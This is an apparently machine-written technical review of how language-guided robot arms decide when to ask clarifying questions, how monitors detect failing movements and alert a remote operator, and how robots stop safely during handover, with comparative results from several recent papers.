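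KnowNo assumes that the robot can carry out whatever step it chooses, and this is the assumption that most clearly hurt results in its own tests. Ren and colleagues tested a mobile robot with an arm in an office kitchen, with instructions such as putting a bowl in the microwave. With a target of 85% and help from an operator, the robot chose correctly in 87% of cases but completed the task in only 76%. Without help, it chose correctly in 62% and completed the task in 51%. The operator's answers improved the robot's choices, but the arm still failed to carry out some of the chosen steps.

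### Asking about movements instead of words

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, dropped that last assumption. Their method, uncertainty-aware policy steering (UPS), takes its options from movements the policy proposes. The robot can detect before it moves if none of them would work.

The policy first generates ten possible movements from the same camera image. One action chunk is too short to show where a movement is heading, so UPS predicts how each movement would continue. A world model, a model trained to predict what the cameras will see after a given movement, produces the next image. The policy generates another chunk from that image, and the two alternate until they have covered a whole phase of the task, such as grasping or placing.

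A Gemini model then describes each imagined ending in a sentence, for example that the robot places the cup in the left bin. UPS merges endings that mean the same thing and adds the option "none of the above". A second Gemini model, the verifier, gives each option a probability, and conformal prediction determines which options remain. Yuan and colleagues used 80 calibration instructions and a target of 85%, the same figures as in the kitchen example.

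What remains on the list determines what the robot does:

- If one movement remains, the robot executes it.
- If several options remain, it asks a question in words, adds the answer to the instruction and checks the list again.
- If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the operator to correct the movement physically, with a device for steering the arm.

The verifier needs some help to recognize the last case. Suppose the plastic bowl stands behind the glass, and all ten imagined movements end with the arm holding the metal bowl. A model that simply chooses the best ending will probably choose the metal bowl, because it is the only bowl on offer. UPS therefore has the verifier first list what the person might have meant and how likely each meaning is, then judge the endings separately for each meaning. The probability of an option y is the sum over the possible meanings θ:

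P(y) = Σ P(y given θ) × P(θ)

If the operator meant the plastic bowl with probability 0.65, and none of the proposed movements reaches it, "none of the above" receives about 0.65 and the metal bowl about 0.35. Both pass a threshold of 0.22, so the robot asks. If the operator answers "plastic", only "none of the above" remains, and the robot requests a correction. Telling the verifier to reason step by step did not work as well. The verifier often found ambiguity where there was none, and in some tests the robot asked nearly every time.

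UPS also differs from KnowNo when an instruction has several acceptable readings. KnowNo requires only one acceptable option to stay on the list, so the robot may act on that option without asking. UPS sets its threshold so that all acceptable options should stay, so if a person says "put the cup in a bin", the robot asks which bin.

Yuan and colleagues tested UPS on a real arm that had to put a cup into one of two bins or insert a block into one of two holes, and on a simulated task of placing a nut on a peg. They compared it with two established ways of collecting corrections. In HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and intervenes whenever they see fit. In EnsembleDAgger, the robot runs several versions of its policy and requests help when they disagree. The table shows the average share of each run's steps in which a person intervened:

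| Task | UPS | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a cup | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Inserting a block | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Placing a nut on a peg (simulated) | 0.058 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The researchers counted a question as one step of effort, reasoning that answering is easier than steering. But a single control step on a robot arm usually lasts a fraction of a second, and reading and answering a question takes longer. The difference between 0.05 and 0.06 for the block could easily disappear if effort were counted another way. On the other hand, the figures leave out the attention that HG-DAgger requires, since its operator has to watch every run in case something goes wrong. The advantage over EnsembleDAgger is large enough that it would remain under most ways of counting. EnsembleDAgger asks for unnecessary help when its policies disagree about how to reach a cup, even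 when all of them would reach it.

Asking questions also improved the results. On 20 ambiguous instructions for the cup, the policy alone succeeded in 35% of runs. An earlier method that also chose between imagined outcomes, but without calibration, succeeded in 50% and made a wrong movement in 40%. With calibrated questions, success rose to 65% and wrong movements fell to 10%. In the remaining 25% of runs, the robot correctly recognized that it could not do the task.

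UPS also uses those cases for training. When the operator corrects a movement, UPS records the difference between the operator's command and what the policy would have done. A small additional model learns to predict this difference, and a classifier learns when to apply it. When the robot resumes work, five of its ten candidate movements include the learned correction and five do not, which preserves the policy's existing abilities. The verifier then needs a new threshold because the policy proposes different movements.

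After this retraining, success rose to 80% on ambiguous cup instructions and was 85% across clear and ambiguous instructions combined. The robot also made wrong movements in four of 20 ambiguous runs, up from two, and no longer declined any job it could not do. These numbers are too small to show a trend, but a robot that has just learned a new task may also misjudge whether it can do that task.

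UPS no longer depends on the arm being able to do what the planner chooses, but it does depend on the imagined outcomes coming true and on their descriptions being correct and complete. Yuan and colleagues got lower success rates on the block and the nut, which they attribute to the world model's difficulty with precise contact. Gripping a bowl by its thin rim would probably be difficult for the same reason, so the arm still needs a way to detect failure while it is moving.

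### The price of needless questions

A robot can satisfy a guarantee by asking about everything, so *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) measured two kinds of error separately. A robot over-asks when it asks even though the instruction is clear, and it oversteps when it acts without asking and is wrong.

Their own method gives the planner worked examples of how to reason about uncertainty. For each of 400 training tasks, people mark which options are acceptable, and the language model explains why. When a new instruction arrives, the system finds the three most similar tasks and adds their explanations to the prompt. The planner then reasons about the new options and can either name the acceptable ones directly or give each option a probability for use with a conformal threshold.

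The researchers tested these versions with GPT-4 Turbo on 200 household tasks, many of which involved a safety risk. The target for the conformal versions was 85%:

| Method | Right option on the list | Asked, all tasks | Over-asked, clear tasks | Overstepped, when acting without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Introspective planning, conformal | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
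| Introspective planning, direct | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

KnowNo came within half a percentage point of its target success rate, but it asked for help with about half of the clear instructions, and it was wrong about a third of the time when it acted alone. Both problems can come from using one threshold for all cases. The threshold has to let in unlikely options to keep the right answer on the list in difficult cases, and this leads to unnecessary questions in easy ones. The model is also sometimes confident in a wrong answer, and the method allows such errors as long as the overall error rate stays within the target.

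The direct version did best on every measure of error in the table, even though it has no guarantee. This weakens the case for conformal prediction. A designer could also estimate the direct version's error rate by testing it on a few hundred labeled cases, and the estimate would hold under much the same condition as the conformal guarantee, that future cases resemble the tested ones. Conformal prediction is still useful if an error rate of 3.8% is too high, because it has a setting that lowers the rate in exchange for more questions, which the direct version lacks.

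Whether a question is needless also depends on what the planner should already know. Liang and colleagues classify the choice between a metal and a plastic bowl for the microwave as clear once safety is considered. On this view, the kitchen arm should take the plastic bowl without asking, and the question in the worked example is unnecessary. That seems right if the camera can reliably recognize metal. If it can't, the robot has good reason to ask. A third bowl that is also microwave-safe would make the instruction ambiguous again.

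A better planner can meet the same guarantee with fewer questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) describes fine-tuning the language model to produce shorter lists, which reduced how often the robot asked for help. In Wang and colleagues' conformal planner, an uncertain robot first looks for another part of the job it can do, and asks a person only if there is none. That planner needed much less help than KnowNo for the same success rate, although it also assumed that the robot's skills never fail.

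An uncertain planner can also consult a larger model before it asks a person. Piatrashyn and colleagues tested this in text-based household and maze games, where a small language model passed its doubtful decisions to a larger one. Passing on about 15% of all decisions was enough to match the performance of the larger model working alone. A larger model can probably settle questions of general knowledge, such as whether metal belongs in a microwave, but the robot still has to ask about preferences, such as which bowl the person likes.

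### When the model hides its probabilities

KnowNo needs the probability the model gives each letter. The companies that sell the leading language models often don't reveal these token probabilities. Yuan and colleagues chose an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, as their verifier because its token probabilities are available, although they needed them only for a comparison. For their main results, they had the model write its probabilities as numbers. These written probabilities worked better in the comparison because the token probabilities were often biased toward certain letters.

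Conformal prediction works with any score, so it can be used even when a model's token probabilities are hidden. Su, Luo and colleagues had already presented a version for such models in *API Is Enough* (2024), and on question-answering tasks it mostly did better than methods that used token probabilities. The hard part is finding a substitute score that separates easy cases from hard ones well.

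A language model can state a probability along with its answer with little extra computation, but these probabilities tend to be too high. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes this overconfidence as systematic and notes that the numbers also depend on how the prompt requests them. A narrower request may help. In the prompts of *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the model rates how much the instruction leaves open on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that the user probably has a preference they did not mention. The model must ask the user a question if the rating is above a set threshold. This separates uncertainty about what the person wants from uncertainty about how to do it, and an operator can usually resolve only the first with a short answer.

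Another substitute is to ask the model the same question ten times and count the answers. Derner tried this with three small current models, each with and without a short reasoning step, and found that the ten answers were unanimous in 74% to 98% of cases. Such counts can hardly show when the model is unsure. If the right option always receives either all the votes or none, every calibration score is 0 or 1, and so is the threshold. The robot then either accepts every unanimous answer or keeps every option and asks each time.

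Derner's own method, CATWAY, combines the ten votes with the language model's ratings of how ambiguous, infeasible and risky the instruction is. A statistical model fitted to 432 labeled household instructions turns these into probabilities that the instruction is clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe. CATWAY then weighs each possible mistake by its severity, which a plain conformal threshold does not do. In Derner's main setting, the penalty is 20 points for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 5 for carrying out an ambiguous one, 4 for refusing a clear one and 1 for asking about a clear one.

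Suppose that "put the bowl in the microwave" is clear with probability 0.90, ambiguous with 0.05, impossible with 0.01 and unsafe with 0.04. Going ahead has an expected penalty of 1.08 points, of which 0.80 comes from the chance of an unsafe outcome. The expected penalty is 0.99 for asking and 3.75 for refusing, so the robot asks. If the chance of an unsafe outcome were 0.01 and the instruction were clear with probability 0.93, the expected penalty would be 0.48 for going ahead and 0.96 for asking, so the robot would go ahead. A designer who considers a microwave fire worse than 20 needless questions can raise the penalty for an unsafe outcome without collecting new cases.

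On 441 household instructions, CATWAY's decisions had an average penalty of 0.28 points, compared with 0.40 for a version of KnowNo's conformal rule that used the ten votes and 0.83 for a simple prompt to execute, ask or refuse. CATWAY carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the household set and two new settings, even after a scripted user insisted. But the simple prompt let through only one unsafe instruction across all six model set-ups, so the test is weak evidence about which method is safer. In the new settings, a factory cell and a delivery robot, CATWAY had no clear advantage over the conformal rule.

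CATWAY had a lower cost but interrupted more often. It went ahead with 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% for the simple prompt. It also needed 11 model responses per decision instead of one. A two-response variant cost 0.33 points on the same instructions. These tests used written scene descriptions and scripted replies, so nobody has yet shown how CATWAY performs with a real arm or how long an operator would put up with its questions.

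## Detecting that a movement is going wrong and calling the operator

After the planner has selected the plastic bowl, a VLA starts to move the arm, and the movement itself can go wrong. The fingers may close just beside the rim, or the arm may push the glass toward the edge of the counter. The operator may be watching another robot, so the kitchen arm needs a monitor that detects problems during the movement and calls the operator.

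Most monitors repeatedly compute a score that should rise when the task is going badly, and raise an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. Monitors differ mainly in the information they use to compute the score, which can come from the policy itself or from the cameras.

### What a monitor can read

Some VLAs output movements as tokens, as a language model does with words, so each token has a probability. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju et al., 2025) tested four simple scores computed from these probabilities as signs of failure. On new tasks, a failed run received a higher score than a successful one in only 54% to 62% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

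*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) gets more information from the tokens by analyzing them in sequence. It computes four numbers for each token: how widely the model spread its probability, how unlikely the chosen token was, and separate estimates of the uncertainty due to ambiguity in the situation and to gaps in what the model has learned. A small network then uses the numbers from a whole action chunk to predict whether the robot should ask for help.

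The result depended heavily on the training labels. When an expert had marked every chunk in the training runs as needing help or not, the network flagged 47% of the steps in failed runs and 5% of the steps in successful ones as needing help. When it was trained only on whether each run had succeeded, the figures were 10.5% and 0.8%. Expert labels are expensive, and Karli and colleagues admit that they are partly subjective. The method also needs a VLA that outputs tokens, which rules out models such as π0.5 that generate continuous movements.

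A policy may also be failing if its successive action chunks disagree. A VLA may plan ten movements, execute five and then plan again, so two chunks in a row cover some of the same moments. The first chunk might pass the glass on the left and the next pass it on the right. STAC samples many possible chunks each time the VLA plans and measures how much the old and new ones differ where they overlap.

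STAC originally used 256 samples, which is too many for a large VLA. Gu and colleagues found that even ten samples made π0 take 1.5 times as long to respond and π0-FAST, a token-based version, 2.2 times as long. On new simulated tasks, STAC ranked failed runs above successful ones in 85% of comparisons for π0-FAST but only 48% for π0, which is no better than chance.

A policy can also be consistently wrong, so *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) combines STAC, which looks for erratic behavior, with a vision-language model that checks whether the task is progressing.

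Vision-language models can judge a scene without access to the policy, but they are slow. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an open model with eight billion parameters that used recent camera frames to judge whether a simulated robot was failing. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successful runs it left alone, was 71%. Each judgment took 2.3 seconds, during which a VLA running at eight hertz produces about 18 new chunks. The paper's own monitor, which reads the VLA's internal state, reached 84% and took about a millisecond. A larger or specially trained model would probably judge better, but it would still have to be fast enough to prevent the failure.

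### Learning what failure looks like

While a VLA turns images and words into movements, it computes long lists of numbers called internal features. Gu and colleagues plotted these for ten simulated tasks and found that the features of failing runs gathered in the same region, even across different tasks. In one run, the features stayed outside this region until the robot dropped a pot.

The SAFE monitor learns to recognize this pattern. A network of one or two layers turns the features from the VLA's last layer into a failure score. One version scores each moment separately and adds up the results, and another has a memory of earlier moments. Both learn from successful and failed runs, with one label per run. The score takes less than a millisecond to compute because the VLA has already produced the features.

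SAFE's threshold changes during the task, since a score that is normal during a difficult grasp may be worrying when the arm is moving through empty space. SAFE computes the average score at each moment across a set of successful runs, then adds a margin wide enough that, for example, 90% of successful runs stay below the threshold from start to finish. This method, conformal prediction applied to whole curves, limits false alarms to about 10% of good runs if new runs resemble the old ones, but it doesn't guarantee how many failures the monitor will catch.

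Gu and colleagues tested SAFE with three VLAs in simulation and one on a real arm, where they collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks. In simulation, SAFE ranked failed runs above successful ones in 81% to 82% of comparisons on tasks it had trained on and 77% to 78% on new tasks, where the best alternative reached 74%.

Using one label for a whole run is convenient but misleading, because a run that ends with a broken glass may consist mostly of good movements. SAFE's training raises those movements' scores too. Park and colleagues' method, Hide-and-Seek, also uses whole-run labels but makes weaker assumptions. It requires the highest score in a failed run to exceed the highest score in a successful one, regardless of when each occurs. It then finds the sharpest rise in score in the failed run and requires the average score to be higher after that point than before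 it.

On a real arm doing kitchen tasks that were not in the training data, Hide-and-Seek had a balanced accuracy of 97%, compared with 88% for the better version of SAFE. On new tasks with cubes, the figures were 91% and 80%. SAFE did slightly better on familiar cube tasks, with 99% compared with 97% for Hide-and-Seek, so the weaker assumptions seem to help mainly on new tasks.

### Falling behind schedule

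All of these trained monitors need examples of failure, which someone has to collect by letting the robot fail. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) avoided this by training a monitor only on successful demonstrations. It estimates how much of the task remains and compares this with how much should remain at that point.

The training labels come from the clock. If a successful run lasts T seconds, the share remaining after t seconds is 1 − t/T. A linear formula with about 2,000 adjustable numbers learns to predict this share from the internal features of π0.5. During a new run, the score is

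score = predicted share remaining − (1 − t/average length of a successful run)

Suppose putting the bowl in the microwave takes 20 seconds on average. After 10 seconds, half of the task should remain. If the monitor's estimate of the fraction remaining is 0.8, the arm is behind by 0.3, which would trigger an alarm if the threshold is 0.25. A run that is ahead of schedule never triggers an alarm. The designer also has to stop the clock while the arm waits for the operator to answer a question, or the waiting time would count as a delay.

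Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the monitor on 300 demonstrations of six simulated tasks and tested it on 600 new runs, half of which failed. They compared it with SAFE, which received an extra 300 failed runs, and with Robometer, a vision-language model built to judge robots' progress from video. The table shows how many failures each had caught at different points, with 5% of successful runs raising a false alarm:

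| Monitor | By a quarter of the run | By half | By three quarters | By the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Probes | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE without memory | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE with memory | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Robometer, after extra training | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |

By the end of a run, Progress Probes had caught slightly fewer failures than the other monitors, though they were trained without any examples of failure. They took 0.026 milliseconds per estimate, compared with about half a second for Robometer. None of the monitors caught more than 77% of failures, and most alarms came in the second half of the run.

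On a real arm, the researchers measured how well the score separated moments before a failure from moments after it. It separated them correctly in 92% of comparisons for moving an open bag of candy and 87% for stacking blocks, but only 26% for pouring coffee beans, which is worse than guessing. A few spilled beans take up little of the camera image, so they may hardly affect the VLA's features. Yet the figure for coffee beans was 84% when the monitor had not trained on that task. Each task had only ten failed runs, so neither coffee figure is reliable.

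### Predicting what the next movement will do

Monitors that read the present state may notice a collision only as it happens. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, added a prediction of where the next action chunk will lead. Their monitor, ReAP, has two parts:

- The detector looks at the current camera images and gives a risk score for what it sees.
- The predictor takes the same images together with the movements the policy has just proposed. It predicts a compact description of the scene after those movements, without drawing the picture itself, and the detector scores that description.

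Either the detector or the predictor can alert the operator. If the gripper is still a few centimeters from the glass but the next chunk of actions would knock the glass over, the detector may detect no problem while the predictor's score rises.

ReAP learns from both successful and failed runs. In a failed run, the target score rises evenly from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, so early movements count as less suspicious than late ones. Liu and colleagues tested two VLAs on ten simulated household tasks. For each VLA, they used 300 runs for training, 50 for choosing settings, 50 successful ones for setting the thresholds, and 150 for the final test. The thresholds change over time, as in SAFE, and each part has its own.

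With the thresholds set to allow about 15% false alarms in each part, one test gave these results:

| VLA | Failures caught | Successful runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 62 of 75 (83%) | 21 of 75 (28%) |
| π0 | 51 of 60 (85%) | 3 of 90 (3%) |

The 28% is well above 15% because a good run counts as a false alarm if either part flags it. But the second part was useful. For OpenVLA, the predictor caught 17 failures that the detector missed, and the detector caught four that the predictor missed. If ReAP had required both parts to agree, it would have caught only 41 failures, with six false alarms.

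Liu and colleagues measured how early the warnings came by having a vision-language model estimate when each failure began. Averaged over several threshold settings, ReAP's alarms came before that point by 8.1% of the run's length for OpenVLA and 4.5% for π0. Alarms from the version of SAFE without memory came after it, by 5.0% and 1.9% respectively. In a 20-second job, ReAP's lead would be about 1.6 or 0.9 seconds, which is enough time for software to hold the arm still but hardly enough for a remote operator to look up, understand the scene and steer. These averages include only the failures that the monitor caught, and the failure start times are approximate.

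A correct alarm near the end of a run may come too late for the operator to save it, but earlier alarms can be less accurate. SAFE is usually trained with the same label for every moment in a failed run, and Liu and colleagues also trained it with their rising target. With that target, SAFE's balanced accuracy for OpenVLA fell from 80% to 69%, but its average alarm came 64% of the way through the run instead of 93%, counting a missed failure as 100%.

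ReAP also ran on a real two-armed robot, with 40 test runs for each of three tasks. Its balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth (69% for SAFE), 90% for stacking plates (89%) and 80% for picking up cubes (68%). The detector needed about 10 milliseconds and the predictor added about 14 to the policy's own computing time. The robot carried on after every alarm so that the researchers could compare all the monitors on identical runs. The test therefore measures how well ReAP recognizes failures, but not how many failures an operator would have prevented.

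New tasks remain difficult for these monitors. When Liu and colleagues left three simulated tasks out of the training data, ReAP's balanced accuracy on them was 68%, and none of the other monitors did better. Park and colleagues used the same VLA and the same set of tasks, and report 83% for Hide-and-Seek on new tasks. They report 78% for SAFE, which reached 65% in Liu and colleagues' test. The two groups trained SAFE differently and left out different tasks. Published rankings alone are therefore a poor basis for choosing a monitor, especially as most come from the developers of the winning monitor. A few dozen labeled runs in the actual kitchen would be more informative.

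### When to call and when to return control

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest rule for turning a score into a decision about whether to call the operator. In this method, a robot learns from an operator's interventions. It predates today's VLAs, but the rule doesn't depend on the type of policy.

ThriftyDAgger estimates novelty and risk. Novelty is how unfamiliar the situation is, which the robot judges by how much several versions of its policy disagree, as in EnsembleDAgger. Risk is 1 minus the estimated chance that the robot will reach the goal from its current state, with later successes counting for less.

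- While the robot is in control, it calls the operator if novelty or risk is above its threshold.
- While the operator is in control, the robot takes over again only if its own proposed movement is close to what the operator is doing and risk is below a second, stricter threshold.

The robot needs to estimate both novelty and risk because a familiar situation can still be dangerous. A feeding robot may have brought a spoon to someone's mouth hundreds of times, but there is still little room for error. In an unfamiliar situation, the risk estimate may be wrong, so novelty alone is enough reason to call the operator.

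The stricter threshold for returning control keeps it from switching rapidly between the robot and the operator. Suppose the robot calls the operator when the risk rises above 0.40, and the risk at four successive moments is 0.38, 0.41, 0.39 and 0.42. If the robot also took control back below 0.40, control would change hands three times. If it waits until the risk falls below 0.20, it calls only once, and the operator can finish the movement.

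Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues' *LazyDAgger* (2021), an earlier method from the same group, includes a formula for the burden of such switches:

burden = L × number of switches + number of operator actions

L is the time one switch takes, measured in actions. If the operator takes over ten times for two actions each, there are 20 switches, and the burden is 20L + 20. If they take over twice for ten actions each, there are four switches, and the burden is 4L + 20. The operator steers for 20 actions in both cases, but if a switch takes as long as ten actions, the burdens are 220 and 60. In fabric-smoothing tests on a real robot, LazyDAgger's two thresholds and other changes reduced switches by 60% compared with an older method that used a single threshold.

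ThriftyDAgger sets its thresholds for calling the operator according to how often the operator is willing to be called. If that is 1% of moments, the novelty and risk thresholds are each set at the value that only 1% of the robot's past moments exceeded. The threshold for returning control is the median risk. Since either novelty or risk can trigger a call, the total can reach 2% of moments if the two rarely coincide.

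Ten people tested ThriftyDAgger by supervising three simulated robots while also doing a concentration task. They performed 58% better on the concentration task than with the next best method, and the robots performed 80% better. A budget for how many calls an operator will accept is easy to explain to them, but it doesn't specify which calls are worth making.

### What a call is worth

A call is worthwhile if the expected loss it prevents is greater than its cost:

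p × A > c

The robot should call the operator when p is greater than c/A, where p is the probability that the robot will fail without help, A is the loss that help would avert if the robot was going to fail, and c is the loss that the call itself causes.

Suppose that a call takes one minute of the operator's time, including the interruption to other work. A broken glass takes up 30 minutes of someone's time in the kitchen, and the operator can prevent two thirds of breakages if called in time. A call therefore saves 20 minutes on average when a glass would otherwise break, so the robot should call when the probability of a breakage is above 1/20, or 5%. A dropped sponge takes up only two minutes, and help would save perhaps one and a half of them, so the robot should call only when the probability of a drop is above 67%. These numbers are invented, but they show why one threshold for the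 whole kitchen makes little sense.

The loss that help can avert, A, also shrinks with time. Waiting for more evidence makes the monitor's estimate of p more certain, but once the glass is falling, A is zero, so calling the operator achieves nothing.

To use this rule, the designers need the probability that a run will fail. A monitor's score isn't a probability, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of such runs fail. The designers can estimate the probability by counting how often runs failed after similar scores in the past, but that estimate depends on how often the robot fails in general.

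Suppose a monitor catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of good runs. In 1,000 tasks, it would raise the following alarms:

| Failures without help | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 1 | about 1 | about 100 | 1% |

The monitor is equally good in all three rows, but as the robot improves, the same threshold produces a larger share of false alarms. With 100 failures, half of the calls warn the operator of a real problem. With ten, the operator gets 11 false alarms for each true one and may stop taking alarms seriously.

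With the invented costs above, a call about the glass is justified if at least 5% of alarms are true, so a rate of 8% is enough and 1% is not. If ten runs fail and at least half of the alarms must be true, the monitor can wrongly flag only about nine of the 990 good runs, or 0.9%. A threshold that strict would usually catch fewer failures too.

Published tests can hide this problem because so many of their runs fail. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' simulated test, half of the runs failed. The monitor caught 64% of the failures and raised false alarms on 5% of the successful runs, so about 93% of its alarms were true. At the same rates, on a robot that succeeds 96% of the time, only about 35% of its alarms would be true.

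Designers should therefore recompute the threshold whenever the robot improves. A fixed call budget doesn't solve the problem, because it keeps the number of calls roughly constant while failures fall. A new policy may also have different internal features, and monitors that use those features would then need retraining. ReAP uses images and proposed movements instead, and kept much of its accuracy when Liu and colleagues moved it between VLAs without retraining. Its balanced accuracy was 82% instead of 87% in one direction, and 68% instead of 77% in the other.

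### Predicting whether help would be useful

An operator can't always help a robot that is in trouble. In the *Q-OIL* experiment, at least three in ten corrections by experienced operators did not improve on what the robot was doing. A good rule for calling the operator therefore has to estimate how much the operator would help, as well as how likely the robot is to fail.

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that learns to predict how much progress a robot would make alone and how much would follow an operator's intervention. The task is exploration, not manipulation. A four-legged robot maps an unfamiliar area, and a remote operator can place waypoints when it gets stuck. The system learned from 134 simulated missions and additional simulated interventions. During training, it received a reward for calls to the operator that led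 to progress and a penalty for calls after which the operator's help achieved nothing.

Twenty people each supervised a real robot for three ten-minute sessions while also checking its object labels. In one session there were no alerts. In another, a fixed rule called them if the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for ten. In the third, the learned system decided when to call:

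| Measure | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by an intervention and progress | None | 47% | 63% |
| Reported workload | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned system called the operator less often, and more of its calls were useful, but more than a third of its calls still did not lead to a successful intervention. Participants did not trust the robot significantly more, and the robot did not recover significantly faster after an alert.

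It is unclear how well this would work for a robot arm. A stuck exploration robot can usually wait, and the newly mapped area gives a quick measure of whether help worked. An arm may have less than a second before it drops a bowl, and whether an intervention was useful may not be clear until the end of the task. The designers of the kitchen arm could start by recording the result of each call. If operators rarely rescue a bad grasp of the rim, the arm should put the bowl down and try again before calling anyone.

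### Failures that raise no alarm

The most dangerous mistake in the kitchen might not look like a failure. Suppose the VLA picks up the metal bowl cleanly and carries it to the microwave. Its tokens may have high probabilities, and its successive chunks may agree. Progress Probes would show the task to be on schedule. Neither part of ReAP takes the instruction as input, so a picture of the metal bowl in the gripper gets the same score whether or not the operator asked for that bowl.

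SAFE has a better chance of catching this, because the VLA's features depend on the instruction as well as the images. SAFE could learn to recognize the error if its training data include runs labeled as failures in which the robot took the wrong object. But the published tests of these monitors don't include a separate detection rate for cases where the robot smoothly performs the wrong task. SAFE would also be little help if the planner made the mistake, because a VLA that receives the step "pick up the metal bowl" and does so is working correctly.

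A slower check is more suitable here. After lifting the bowl, but before reaching into the microwave, the arm can pause for a few seconds while a vision-language model compares the object in the gripper with the operator's instruction. The model should receive the operator's original words and any answers they gave, because the planner's version of the step may contain the error. If the model can't tell whether the bowl is metal, the robot can send the operator a close-up and ask.

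## Stopping safely while the operator takes over

Suppose the kitchen arm is moving at 0.25 meters per second when its monitor alerts the operator, who needs five seconds to look at the screen, understand the scene and take the joystick. If the arm keeps going, it travels 1.25 meters before anyone steers it. The five-second figure is only illustrative, but even if the operator responded in two seconds, the arm would travel half a meter first.

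Software can stop the arm much sooner than an operator can. Suppose the arm is moving at 25 centimeters per second. If a program needs a tenth of a second to send the stop command and the arm then slows evenly over two tenths, the arm travels 2.5 centimeters before it begins to brake and another 2.5 while braking. The robot therefore has to come to a safe stop by itself before the operator takes over.

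### Three kinds of stop

A robot can stop by cutting its power, by braking under control and then cutting the power, or by braking and then holding its position with the motors on. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, calls these stop categories 0, 1 and 2. Universal Robots' *Glossary*, from a maker of robot arms, describes how each one affects the arm's movement. The difference matters if the gripper is carrying a full glass of water:

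| Stop category | What the arm does | Likely result with a full glass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power at once, and each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its path | Water spills, and a gripper that needs power to grip may let go |
| 1 | Brakes along its path, then loses power | Little water spills, but the gripper may let go after the stop |
| 2 | Brakes along its path and stays in place with the motors on, while a safety system checks that it does not move | The glass stays in the gripper |

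Category 2 is best for the glass, but it needs electricity and a working controller and motors. Universal Robots' arms use category 0 when they exceed a safety limit or when a safety-related part of the control system has a fault. A faulty controller might not brake smoothly, so a spilled glass is the lesser risk. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot systems, calls this kind of ordering a fallback ladder, which prioritizes responses that don't depend on the failed part. It also warns that cutting power may release a load. A gripper that stays closed without power, for example with a spring, removes much of the conflict between cutting power and holding the load.

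The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 according to the Northern Ireland Assembly, has similar rules. A normal stop ends with the power off. If the power has to stay on, the machine must monitor and maintain the standstill. An emergency stop must act as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. If the power or the network connection fails, the machine must not drop anything it is holding, so a gripper that opens in a power cut is hard to justify.

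### Policies that cannot stop halfway

A program outside the VLA can hold the arm still, but the VLA may get control back in the middle of a task. Suppose the operator lifts the metal bowl to move it out of the way, then lets go of the joystick while the bowl is near the microwave, and the VLA continues from there. A VLA trained never to put metal in the microwave should stop.

In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the developers of ReAP, found that such training often fails in this situation. In simulation, they let a VLA called OpenVLA-OFT begin one of 11 forbidden tasks, such as turning on a stove or putting a wine bottle on a rack. They then replaced it with a version trained not to do that task. The switch came either ten control steps after the gripper first closed or halfway between that point and the end.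 They call this switch a "takeover", although no person took part.

The table shows averages over three groups of tasks. A physical incident is a dropped object or another object falling.

| Training of the second policy | Finished the task when it began from the start | Finished the task after a takeover | Physical incident after a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 98.1% | 99.7% | 12.1% |
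| To get the forbidden movements wrong | 1.1% | 12.2% | 16.3% |
| To avoid the forbidden movements and keep other skills | 1.5% | 31.9% | 19.9% |
| To return to the starting position | 0.2% | 11.6% | 4.1% |
| To hold still at every stage (SAFI) | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |

All four kinds of training would have looked successful in a test that always began at the start of the task. Some failures were also much worse than the averages suggest. The policy trained to return to its starting position never turned on the stove when it began at the start of the task, but did so in 97.5% of early takeovers and all later ones. In later takeovers with the wine bottle, it never finished the task, but 65% of its runs had a physical incident. Liu and colleagues compare this to language models that normally refuse a harmful request but continue a harmful answer once given its opening words.

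Their own method, State-Aware Fallback Imitation (SAFI), gives the policy something definite to do at every stage. The researchers take recorded demonstrations of the forbidden task and keep the camera images and the instruction, but change the movements that the policy should learn. The arm's new target is to stay where it is. The gripper repeats its command from that moment, so a closed gripper stays closed. The policy learns from these altered recordings and from unaltered recordings of permitted tasks at the same time:

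total error = error on holding still + error on permitted tasks

Each error is the average difference between the policy's outputs and their targets. The outputs are on a scale where −1 and 1 mark the ends of a movement's usual range, so the target for standing still depends on that range. If the range is −2 to 6 millimeters per step, an output of 0 moves the arm 2 millimeters, the middle of the range. The correct output for standing still is 2 × (0 + 2)/(6 + 2) − 1 = −0.5.

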